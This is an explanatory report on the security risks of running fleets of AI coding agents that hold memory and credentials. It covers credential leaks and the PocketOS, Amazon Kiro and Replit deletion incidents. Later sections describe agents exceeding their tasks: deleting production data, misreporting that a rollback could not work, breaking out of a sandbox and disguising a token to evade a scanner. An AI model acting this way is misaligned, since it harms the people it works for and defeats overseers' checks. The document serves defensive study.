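# Fleets of coding agents with memory and credentials: the risks of broad permissions and how to limit them

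## Coding agents, and what it means to run many of them with memory and keys

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. According to *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), the write-up of a talk on coordinating several agents, most developers worked with one such assistant at a time until about the autumn of 2025, typing a request, waiting and correcting the result. Some developers and companies now run fleets, meaning several coding agents working at the same time for one person or organisation. The agents often keep notes between sessions, and they can often use the passwords and keys of the person who started them. People have sensible reasons for allowing this, but it also lets an agent's mistake, or a sentence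 planted by a stranger, affect much more than the task the agent was given.

### How a coding agent works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a web application's login module. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, adds that request to the context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. The window already contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and usually a file of notes about the repository (the folder that holds the project's code and its history).

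The model outputs only text. When part of that text has the form of a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite, the harness checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs it as an ordinary command on the machine. The harness adds the command's text output to the context window and runs the model again on the whole of it. If the output shows that two tests failed and gives the file and line, the next tool call might open the file, a later one might change a line, and another might rerun the tests. This continues until the model writes a reply with no tool call.

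The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness can start programs, rewrite folders and open network connections under the identity of the person who launched it. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that comes with the user's account rather than with the task. The paper argues that security belongs to the architecture and its permissions, not to the model's behaviour. Hegelich and colleagues propose their own harness design, so they have a stake in that conclusion, but the division of labour between model and harness is hard to dispute. Training can keep a model from proposing a harmful command, but if the model does propose one, the harness and operating system can still be set up to make it fail.

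The model receives everything as text in a single window, including the contents of files, web pages and bug reports that the agent opens. Nothing in the window reliably separates those contents from the user's request. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model follows as if its user had written it. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions" (quoted by Hegelich and colleagues).

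Many agents also use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, to reach services beyond the machine, such as a ticket board or a database. An MCP server gives the agent a set of tools, each with a name and a plain-language description, and the model chooses among them largely based on that text. The protocol standardises the connection, but protection has to come from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues (2025), whom the same paper cites, write that MCP "does not include mechanisms for runtime isolation or privilege control".

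Most of these services require a credential, such as a password, key or token, as proof of the right to act. A service generally cannot determine from a valid token whether the developer or the developer's agent sent it.

The standard for judging an agent's permissions is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and that a system should start from no access and grant permissions from there. Hegelich and colleagues observe that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because an installed agent inherits the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and anyone who wants it to have less access has to remove some.

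### From a few terminals to 30,000 agents

The simplest fleet is a set of coding agents running in separate terminal windows. In October 2025 the open-source developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, described running Claude Code and Codex side by side in different directories. If he wanted two agents on one repository, he made a fresh copy of it. He had been skeptical of running agents in parallel because he can review only one significant change at a time, but he found it useful first for work that needs little review: research, explanations of existing code, and small maintenance jobs. By November he had run agents in six windows at once, each on a different repository and all following the same upgrade instructions. Peter Steinberger, another heavy user whom Willison quotes, was running three to eight agents at once, most of them in the same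 folder, because he found that fastest.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of its task. Each has its own context window, and the main benefit is more context space. Willison noted in March 2026 that context windows generally top out at around a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that benchmarks frequently report better results below 200,000. In one of Osmani's demonstrations, a single prompt asks for a bookmarks manager, and the parent agent divides the job into a database layer, input checks and web routes. Subagents build the database layer and the input checks in parallel and write a short report on each. Another subagent starts on the routes once both reports exist. Claude Code also has an experimental "agent teams" feature, in which agents claim tasks from a shared list and message one another without going through a lead agent. Osmani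 advises keeping such a team to three to five agents.

*I Built a 35-Agent AI Coding Swarm That Runs Overnight* (Dostal, 2026) describes a script of about 2,400 lines, called the director, that assigns tasks to a fleet of coding agents. Every two minutes it checks Dostal's project board for new tickets. For each ticket, it identifies the repository and creates a git worktree (a separate working folder with its own branch) so that agents on the same project do not overwrite each other's files. It then starts a Claude Code session whose context contains the ticket, its comments, the repository's rules and relevant notes from earlier sessions. The session launches subagents to research, write, test and review the change. The session then pushes the code to the hosting service, opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the main code) and updates the ticket. Two machines in Dostal's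 house can together run 35 sessions and process 20 to 40 tickets a night. Over seven weeks he logged more than 6,500 runs, with 1,047 on the busiest day.

Other fleets run on rented machines. A developer can assign a task to a cloud agent, close the laptop and come back to a pull request. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Cursor all sell such agents. Part of the appeal is that the agents don't run on the developer's own computer. Willison sent his riskier tasks to the cloud because the worst outcome he could foresee there was a leak of his source code, most of which is public anyway.

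In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. As a test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and produced over a million lines of code. Some people were sceptical of the announcement because the project's automated checks were failing and it came without build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison built the browser himself and found that it displayed real pages legibly, but with obvious glitches.

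*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one person running a large fleet. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He set up about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents, and ran them over 11 days in May. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. When he tried to run the loop on all 1,448 source files, it went wrong in about two minutes. One agent set aside the uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and then a command reset the folder to its last saved state. Giving every agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid such commands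 and divided the work among four worktrees with 16 agents in each, about 64 agents at the peak.

The port passed Bun's whole test suite before Sumner merged it. He reports 19 known regressions since then, all fixed, and a cost of around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his comparison with human labour deserves some caution. His description of the mishaps is probably more reliable, since it makes the product look worse.

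Anthropic's fleet is at the top of the range. In September 2026 the company published figures about its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Those agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports. At that volume people can read only a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and about 50 cases a week went to a human.

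Enthusiasts and vendors wrote nearly all of these accounts, which show how far people have taken the practice but reveal little about the ordinary developer. Osmani, who favours the practice, judged in March 2026 that most developers were still at the third or fourth of eight levels of AI use. Coordinating many agents starts at the sixth. Use of coding agents in general is far broader. By mid-2026 Claude Code alone was producing 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5% of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Claude's share of Anthropic's production code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80%.

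### Why people hand over notes, keys and permissions

A coding agent loses the contents of its context window when a session ends, so the next agent on a similar ticket starts from nothing and can repeat the same mistake. Dostal found that larger windows helped but did not solve the problem. His agents therefore search a shared store of nearly 16,000 notes before they begin and record the outcome when they finish, so if an Android build fails, the next agent to attempt it is warned. The developer also no longer has to explain the project every morning. In Osmani's version, the notes are in a file called AGENTS.md, which every agent loads at the start of a session.

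Notes that agents write for themselves are popular and convenient, but it is less clear how much they improve the work. Osmani cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich in which instruction files written by developers raised success rates by about 4%, while files written by a language model lowered them by about 3% on average and added over 20% to the running cost. He concludes that an agent should never write to AGENTS.md directly and that a lead should approve every line. The result may not apply to Dostal's store of past outcomes, which is a different kind of record.

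An agent without credentials can edit files and run local tests, but a person then has to push the branch, open the pull request and close the ticket. In Dostal's overnight system the agents take these steps themselves, so they need credentials that each service will accept. They also need a login to use the model. Dostal first tried logging in separately inside his containers (walled-off environments in which he runs some of the agents), then passing the login in as a setting, then copying it in when he built them. Every attempt broke when a container restarted or the token expired. He then connected the live credentials file on the host machine to the containers, with permission to write to it, and this worked. It was a reasonable engineering choice because he logs in once and the containers stay logged in, but it also gives every agent in them access to the file.

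Developers give agents broad permissions to avoid being interrupted. A harness can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow one action, and a developer with a single agent can answer it in a second. With six agents, the prompts appear in six windows, and an agent that asks overnight waits until morning. Willison turned approvals off for tasks where he felt sure that no malicious instructions could get into the context, though he said he ought to be running those agents in containers to limit the damage if something went wrong. For his six simultaneous upgrades, he also switched off the sandbox, the enforced boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Sumner could not approve code line by line, since at the peak his agents were writing about 1,300 lines a minute. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems and having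 Claude correct the loops that produced them.

### The login module on a working laptop

The developer with the failing login tests also looks after the live service from the same laptop, so it holds production keys as well as the repository. One key opens the customer database, and another controls the company's cloud account. The agent runs under the developer's own user account, loads notes from earlier sessions, and can fetch packages from the internet. The developer has switched off most permission prompts because they kept interrupting the work.

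To do this job, the agent only has to read the repository, change files in the login module and its tests, and run the test command, perhaps against a test database with invented customers. It doesn't need a production key. Under least privilege, the agent would have only the permissions it needs, but this one can open nearly any file and run nearly any command that the developer can. The instruction "fix the failing tests in the login module" doesn't give the harness a list of which files on the laptop belong to the job. If the developer has four more agents working on other tickets in other worktrees, all four have the same access.

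## How a coding agent reaches its user's secrets, and where the secrets end up

The developer asked the agent on that laptop to fix the login tests. Nobody gave it the key to the customer database, but the key was on the same disk. Whether the agent can open the key depends on what the operating system checks when a program tries to open a file, and that check doesn't take the agent's task into account.

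### One account for the developer and the agent

On macOS and Linux, every running program carries the numeric ID of the user who started it. When a program tries to open a file, the system compares that ID with the file's owner and permissions. An agent launched from the developer's terminal carries the developer's ID, and so does everything the agent launches, such as git, a package manager or the test runner. The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that these permissions check users and groups, not intent. Making a key file readable only by its owner therefore keeps out other people with accounts on the machine, but not the agent, which counts as the owner. Windows uses a different kind of identifier, with the same result.

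So the agent has ambient authority over the key, as ordinary developer tools always have. A text editor could read the production key just as easily, but it mostly opens the files its user picks, while an agent picks its own files and commands, partly based on text that other people wrote.

A harness can add its own rules, such as forbidding the agent to open a certain file. These rules help, but they only cover the routes that the harness checks. Microsoft (2026) found a gap in Claude Code Action, the version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's automation. The harness could strip secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open a special Linux file that exposes the same values, including the Anthropic API key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files. Knostic, a security vendor, recommends rules that deny access to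 files of secrets, but warns that they are not guaranteed to work, and eve.gd (2026) argues that Claude Code's guardrails for such files are insufficient. According to the essay on local agents, enforcement requires a limit outside the agent, at the level of the operating system, because a rule inside the agent is only a policy.

### Where the secrets lie

Most secrets on a developer's machine are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, often from any computer. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) calls this "ambient bearer secrets" and lists it as one of four ways agents' credentials fail. He is proposing a replacement that he has not yet fully built, but his description fits nearly every place where a developer keeps a key.

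The nearest secrets are usually in a file named .env in the project folder, which stores the application's settings as plain text, often including database passwords and service keys. Developers normally tell git to ignore the file, which keeps it out of commits but doesn't stop a process on the machine from reading it. Only the file's ownership restricts who can read it, and the agent runs as the owner. Some secrets are in the code itself. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found at least one in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it also has unusually good data.

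Other keys are in the developer's home folder, outside the project. These include access keys for cloud providers' tools and private keys for SSH, the standard way to log in to remote servers. Strict permissions on these files again stop only other accounts. A passphrase on an SSH key gives more protection because it encrypts the file. But developers who use one often load the key into a helper program so they type the passphrase only once per session. Any process under their account that can reach the helper can then use it to sign a login without reading the key.

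Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to the programs it starts. If a developer sets a GitHub token in a terminal and launches the agent from there, the agent gets the token, and so does every test runner and install script the agent runs. Many developers set their tokens in the file that configures every new terminal, so the tokens are present in each one they open. A process can always read its own environment, so someone has to remove the secret before the process starts.

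An agent can use a developer's credentials through a command-line tool without those credentials entering its context window. Once the developer has logged in to GitHub's tool or a cloud provider's, the tool stores a token and attaches it to each request. An agent that runs the tool therefore acts with the developer's full rights on that service. Hiding the token's file from the model would not stop it from running a command that deletes a server. The account's permissions on the service determine what the agent can do.

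MCP servers add more credentials. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets services issue limited tokens that expire. GitGuardian observes that official setup guides often tell users to paste the key directly into a configuration file. An MCP server on the same machine can also inherit the environment. GitGuardian (2026) describes a now-fixed flaw in Amazon's coding assistant that let a server from a stranger's repository start with the developer's live cloud keys.

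GitGuardian searched public GitHub for MCP configuration files and found 24,008 different secrets in them for 2025. It tested them where it could, and 2,117 (8.8%) worked at the time. The count covers only what people published, so it gives little indication of how many MCP keys are in private repositories or on laptops. A person may also have written any given file without an agent's help.

### What the keychain protects against

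The keychain is the operating system's encrypted store for credentials. It is called Keychain on macOS and Credential Manager on Windows, and many Linux desktops use GNOME Keyring or a similar service. The encryption protects the contents if someone steals the disk or copies the store's file. It does much less against a program that runs while the user is logged in, because the store usually unlocks at login and stays unlocked for the session so that background tools don't have to keep asking for a password. An agent that works overnight under a logged-in account therefore usually runs while the store is unlocked.

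The systems differ in what happens when a program then asks for an item.

On macOS, an item in the ordinary login keychain has a list of programs that may read it without asking the user. The program that created the item is normally on the list. If another program requests the secret, macOS shows a dialog that names the program and the item. The user can deny the request, allow it once or choose "Always Allow", which adds the program to the list. So an agent can't silently read a password that the developer's mail program saved.

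The check only covers which program requests the item, though, not why. A developer might save a token with Apple's general command-line tool for the keychain, which puts that tool on the item's list of allowed programs. Another process can then run the same tool and may get the token without a dialog. Choosing "Always Allow" for a general-purpose program, such as the Python interpreter, has a similar effect because many unrelated scripts run through it. macOS also has a newer, stricter kind of keychain storage that ties items to an application's signed identity, but many command-line tools don't use it.

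Windows has no such dialog for the Credential Manager entries where applications usually keep their tokens. Credential Manager encrypts the entries for the user, but a process in the user's session can request one and receive it in readable form. Once GNOME Keyring is unlocked, programs that can reach the service can likewise ask it for any item. Security researchers have reported this as a vulnerability. GNOME's developers dispute that, arguing that untrusted programs should never be able to contact the service. Their position is coherent, but it relies on a sandbox to block that contact, and on most setups an agent that runs directly in the developer's terminal has no sandbox by default.

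A keychain is still better than a plain file. An agent searching the project for a database address can come across a password in .env by accident, but not one in the keychain, which a program has to request specifically. But the keychain doesn't stop a logged-in tool from fetching its own token and using it on the agent's behalf. Containers and build servers often have no desktop login and therefore no keychain, so tools there tend to fall back on files, like the live credentials file that Dostal connected to his containers.

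### How much is within reach

Surveys of the secrets on ordinary machines are scarce because few people would let a researcher search their disk, but data stolen in a malware campaign provides a sample. In late 2025, the malware Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and collected secrets from machines that installed them. GitGuardian ran its own detector over the stolen data and found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as terminal settings, build output and editor configuration, so deleting the copy in .env would leave the others.

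The text of GitGuardian's full report says about 30% of machines held more than ten secrets, while its web summary, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), says 44%. The bar chart supports the 44% figure, with 3,074 of the 6,943 machines above ten. The chart must include repeated copies or secrets that several machines share, because the 405 machines it puts above 100 would alone hold more than 40,000.

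The sample also differs from typical laptops, because every machine had installed an infected package and 59% were CI/CD runners, the servers that automatically build and test code. But the malware didn't search agents' memory folders or editor caches, so GitGuardian thinks the real number on developers' machines is higher. Shai-Hulud 2 collected all of this without a coding agent, but an agent on the same machines could have reached the same files.

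### After the agent reads a secret

Suppose one of the failing login tests can't connect to its database, so the agent opens .env to check the address. It needs only the line for the test database, but the file also contains the production database's password, and the harness adds the whole file to the context window.

The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the harness sends the context window there, including the password. It sends the password again with each later call while the file that contains it remains in the window. How long the provider keeps the password depends on the contract and the settings. A production password has now left the company during a routine repair, without any attack, and the developer may never notice because the agent fixed the test.

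TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by the security company NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions were to take an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. In that session, it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

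NordLayer's own monitoring product found the incident, and TechRadar's account names neither the company nor the assistant, so outsiders can't check the details. But the incident as described doesn't require the assistant to behave unusually. The instructions pointed it to a file when the job needed only one token, and an assistant that starts each session afresh will follow the same instructions every time.

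Some tools have sent out more data than the model needed. According to Sonar, which sells code-checking software, a security researcher recorded xAI's Grok Build agent uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a fake API key and a database password in a .env file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic.

Copies also build up on the developer's side. Coding tools commonly save a transcript of each session, so the production password may be there as well as in .env. If the agent writes down how it got the database connection to work, the password can end up in its notes too, and later sessions will load it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and deployment notes that developers had committed to public repositories.

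### The approval that saved the password

Apiiro's main finding concerns a Claude Code settings file that many users didn't know held secrets. When Claude Code asks to run a command, users can answer "Yes, and don't ask again" to reduce interruptions. The harness then saves a rule in the settings file, inside the project folder, so that it can recognise the command next time. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* uses a dummy example to show that if the rule records the exact command, and the command included a token, the file now contains the token in plain text.

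Claude Code tries to keep this file out of git by adding an exclusion to the developer's personal git settings when it creates the file. That exclusion stays on one computer, so it doesn't work if a colleague clones the project on another machine. It also fails if someone had already committed the file, or if the folder becomes a repository later. The security blogger who writes ironPeak found that he had committed his own file this way, including secrets from commands he had approved after a half-second glance.

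Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of the file between 1 and 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets. These included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights. Apiiro then widened the search to older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the fullest account of the counts.

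Apiiro also tried to trace who had committed the files, using a set of 1,105 repositories. These are probably the repositories that held the current files with secrets, since the two counts are close. In 539 of them, about half, a commit that changed the settings file listed Claude as co-author. This shows that the agent took part in committing the file, but it may not have written the secret, and the developer may have asked for the file to be included.

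Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Although Apiiro sells application security, its results suggest that the problem affects only a small minority of files. But two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged only 564 and 643 of those 1,122 files, and 215 got past both. Scanners look for the recognisable format of a service's keys, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which can look like any other word.

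Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool excludes the file from git when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. He also said the team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks. GitGuardian disputes that the files were created by hand, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). In all of the roughly 3,000 occurrences it examined, the secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that the harness wrote the rules. The gaps in the exclusion are enough to explain how the files then got into git.

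GitGuardian's count, published on 9 November, is much larger, at 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 repositories. Of those credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The count covers everything developers pushed to public GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, while Apiiro looked at what was still public in early November. Many of the repositories or files are probably no longer public. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why it fell.

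The same settings file has also leaked through npm. Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, monitored about 46,500 new or updated packages and found the file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files, across 30 packages, contained credentials, including tokens for publishing to npm. That share, one in 13, isn't really comparable with Apiiro's much lower 1.1%, because Lakera's sample is small and its list includes passwords for test accounts. npm packages include every file their authors don't exclude, and these authors had no warning that the settings file was there.

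### Secrets in the code that agents commit

An agent can also put a secret directly into the code. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the public commits naming Claude Code as co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 in December, about the same as for human commits. GitGuardian must have calculated the yearly and monthly figures differently, because a yearly average of 32 leaking commits per 1,000 shouldn't exceed a monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000.

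Commit size accounts for some of the gap. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so a similar rate of leaks per line would produce about twice as many per commit. The size difference had also disappeared by the end of the year. GitGuardian notes that the decline followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that better models or better working habits caused it, but its data can't separate the two. It also stresses that a developer controls what goes into a commit, though this applies less to fleets like Dostal's, whose agents push code while he sleeps. The comparison includes only commits with Claude's co-author line, which developers can leave out.

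Once a secret is public, deleting the file that contains it does little to protect it. Git keeps earlier versions, and other people may have copies of the repository. Published npm packages are permanent, according to Lakera, and GitGuardian found the same access token in 559 versions of one public container image. The owner has to replace the credential at the service that issued it, and often doesn't. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian found working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

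## Damage done by agents without an attacker

A password in the context window does no harm until someone uses it, and sometimes the agent itself uses it. Suppose the agent on the developer's laptop has read .env, but the test database password in that file no longer works because a colleague has changed it. The agent tries the production password from the same file. It connects, and then empties the production users table to give the tests a clean start.

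Each of these steps is normal in software work, where people often get past errors by finding the right setting. But nothing marks the production password as belonging to a different job. Even if the harness has a rule about dangerous commands, it can't detect that this table holds real customer data. The developer didn't forbid any of this, because fixing a login test has nothing to do with production.

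### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway, the company that hosts it. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete volumes. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion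 would affect only staging.

Later retellings disagree about the key. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says it was an AWS key. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says PocketOS had granted the agent access to Railway, and that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. Both versions conflict with the first-hand accounts. Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine.

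Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The ordinary backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from his clients, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

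More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Abdelwahab reports that the customer eventually got all its data back, and Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*, 2026). Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, even those who haven't set up their own.

The agent's "confession", which got much of the attention, is weak evidence about the cause. A model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context window, and it may not match whatever produced the decision. Futurism also cautions that Crane's account leans heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. The confession is still useful because it quotes the rule the agent said it broke, which forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The deletion wasn't a git command, so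 the rule's wording didn't cover it, though a careful engineer would have applied the rule anyway.

### Cost Explorer and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud use to track their spending, went down in one region. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Its four sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (The Verge, 2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

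Amazon acknowledges the interruption but calls it user error. It says the cause was a misconfigured role, which could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries. It denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

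The role's excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked, or whether someone had turned off Kiro's requests for approval. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers let the agent fix the issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were turned off, but the source is anonymous and Amazon's review of the outage is internal. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, has published a step-by-step reconstruction that includes the engineer's prompt and Kiro's reasoning, but it gives no source for either, so the exact task remains unknown. The reports mention no lost data, only hours of lost service while AWS restored the system.

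### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, several generations of models ago, Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had declared a code freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the deletion happened even though he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The trade publication @IT reports that he gave this instruction eleven times and that more than 1,200 records were lost.

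A Replit coding agent was working on the development version, but it could also write to the live database, and it deleted the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this should never have been possible. The instruction to freeze changes existed only as text in the agent's context window, so nothing stopped a command that broke it.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't bring the data back. He tried it anyway, and in a post that LatestLY reproduces he wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's remedies include separate development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

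### When the safeguard is the obstacle

In these three cases the agent used access it already had, but an internal model at OpenAI broke through a restriction. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an evaluation, it found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to open a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result.

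In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, and the model disguised the token so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

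OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, which it had found to be a weakness. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session so far, not just the latest action, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

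That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the replayed model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions again. "Low severity" is also too mild a label for one of the misses, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three smaller examples from Anthropic staff using Claude Code. In each, an automated reviewer, a second model that checks actions before they run, blocked the agent. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle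 of training runs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. If the reviewer had allowed this, the account would have gained another credential that, like Crane's domain token, had far more power than its purpose required.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote the reviewer, so we can't use them to judge what the reviewer missed. But they show that the pattern occurs inside a company that knows these models well.

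### How common this is

Cases like these can't show how often agents cause accidental damage. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) counts at least ten documented incidents across six tools between October 2024 and February 2026. It covers only accidents that became public, and there is no count of the sessions in which an agent could have done similar damage. Given how widely developers use these agents, ten incidents could reflect a tiny risk per session, but they could also be a small fraction of the real total, because a company that quietly restores a lost database has little reason to announce the loss. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry for the Replit case summarises press reports, so it can't correct for unreported incidents. Anthropic has published rates of unrequested harm, but only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

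The comparison with people is just as uncertain. Engineers deleted production databases long before coding agents existed, and ordinary software causes outages too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) notes that a more serious AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. A fair comparison would need people and agents doing the same tasks with the same access, and would have to count near misses. Abdelwahab says that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That is plausible, but he offers no figures.

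Accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026) reports that in September an agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders.

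### Whether the permissions or the model is at fault

Amazon puts the blame on permissions. One way to test that is to keep the agent's decision the same and change what surrounded it.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Cost Explorer | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential | A token for domains only would have stopped the deletion | A role without the right to delete the environment would have stopped it | Read-only access would have stopped it, along with much of the agent's legitimate work |
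| Separate production account | Helps only if no production key is on the machine | Little help if the task itself was in production | Would have stopped it |
| Delayed deletion | Crane could have undone it the same afternoon | Might have shortened the outage | The rollback did a similar job |
| Independent backup | Restored the data | Little help, because the loss was service time | A second chance if the rollback had failed |

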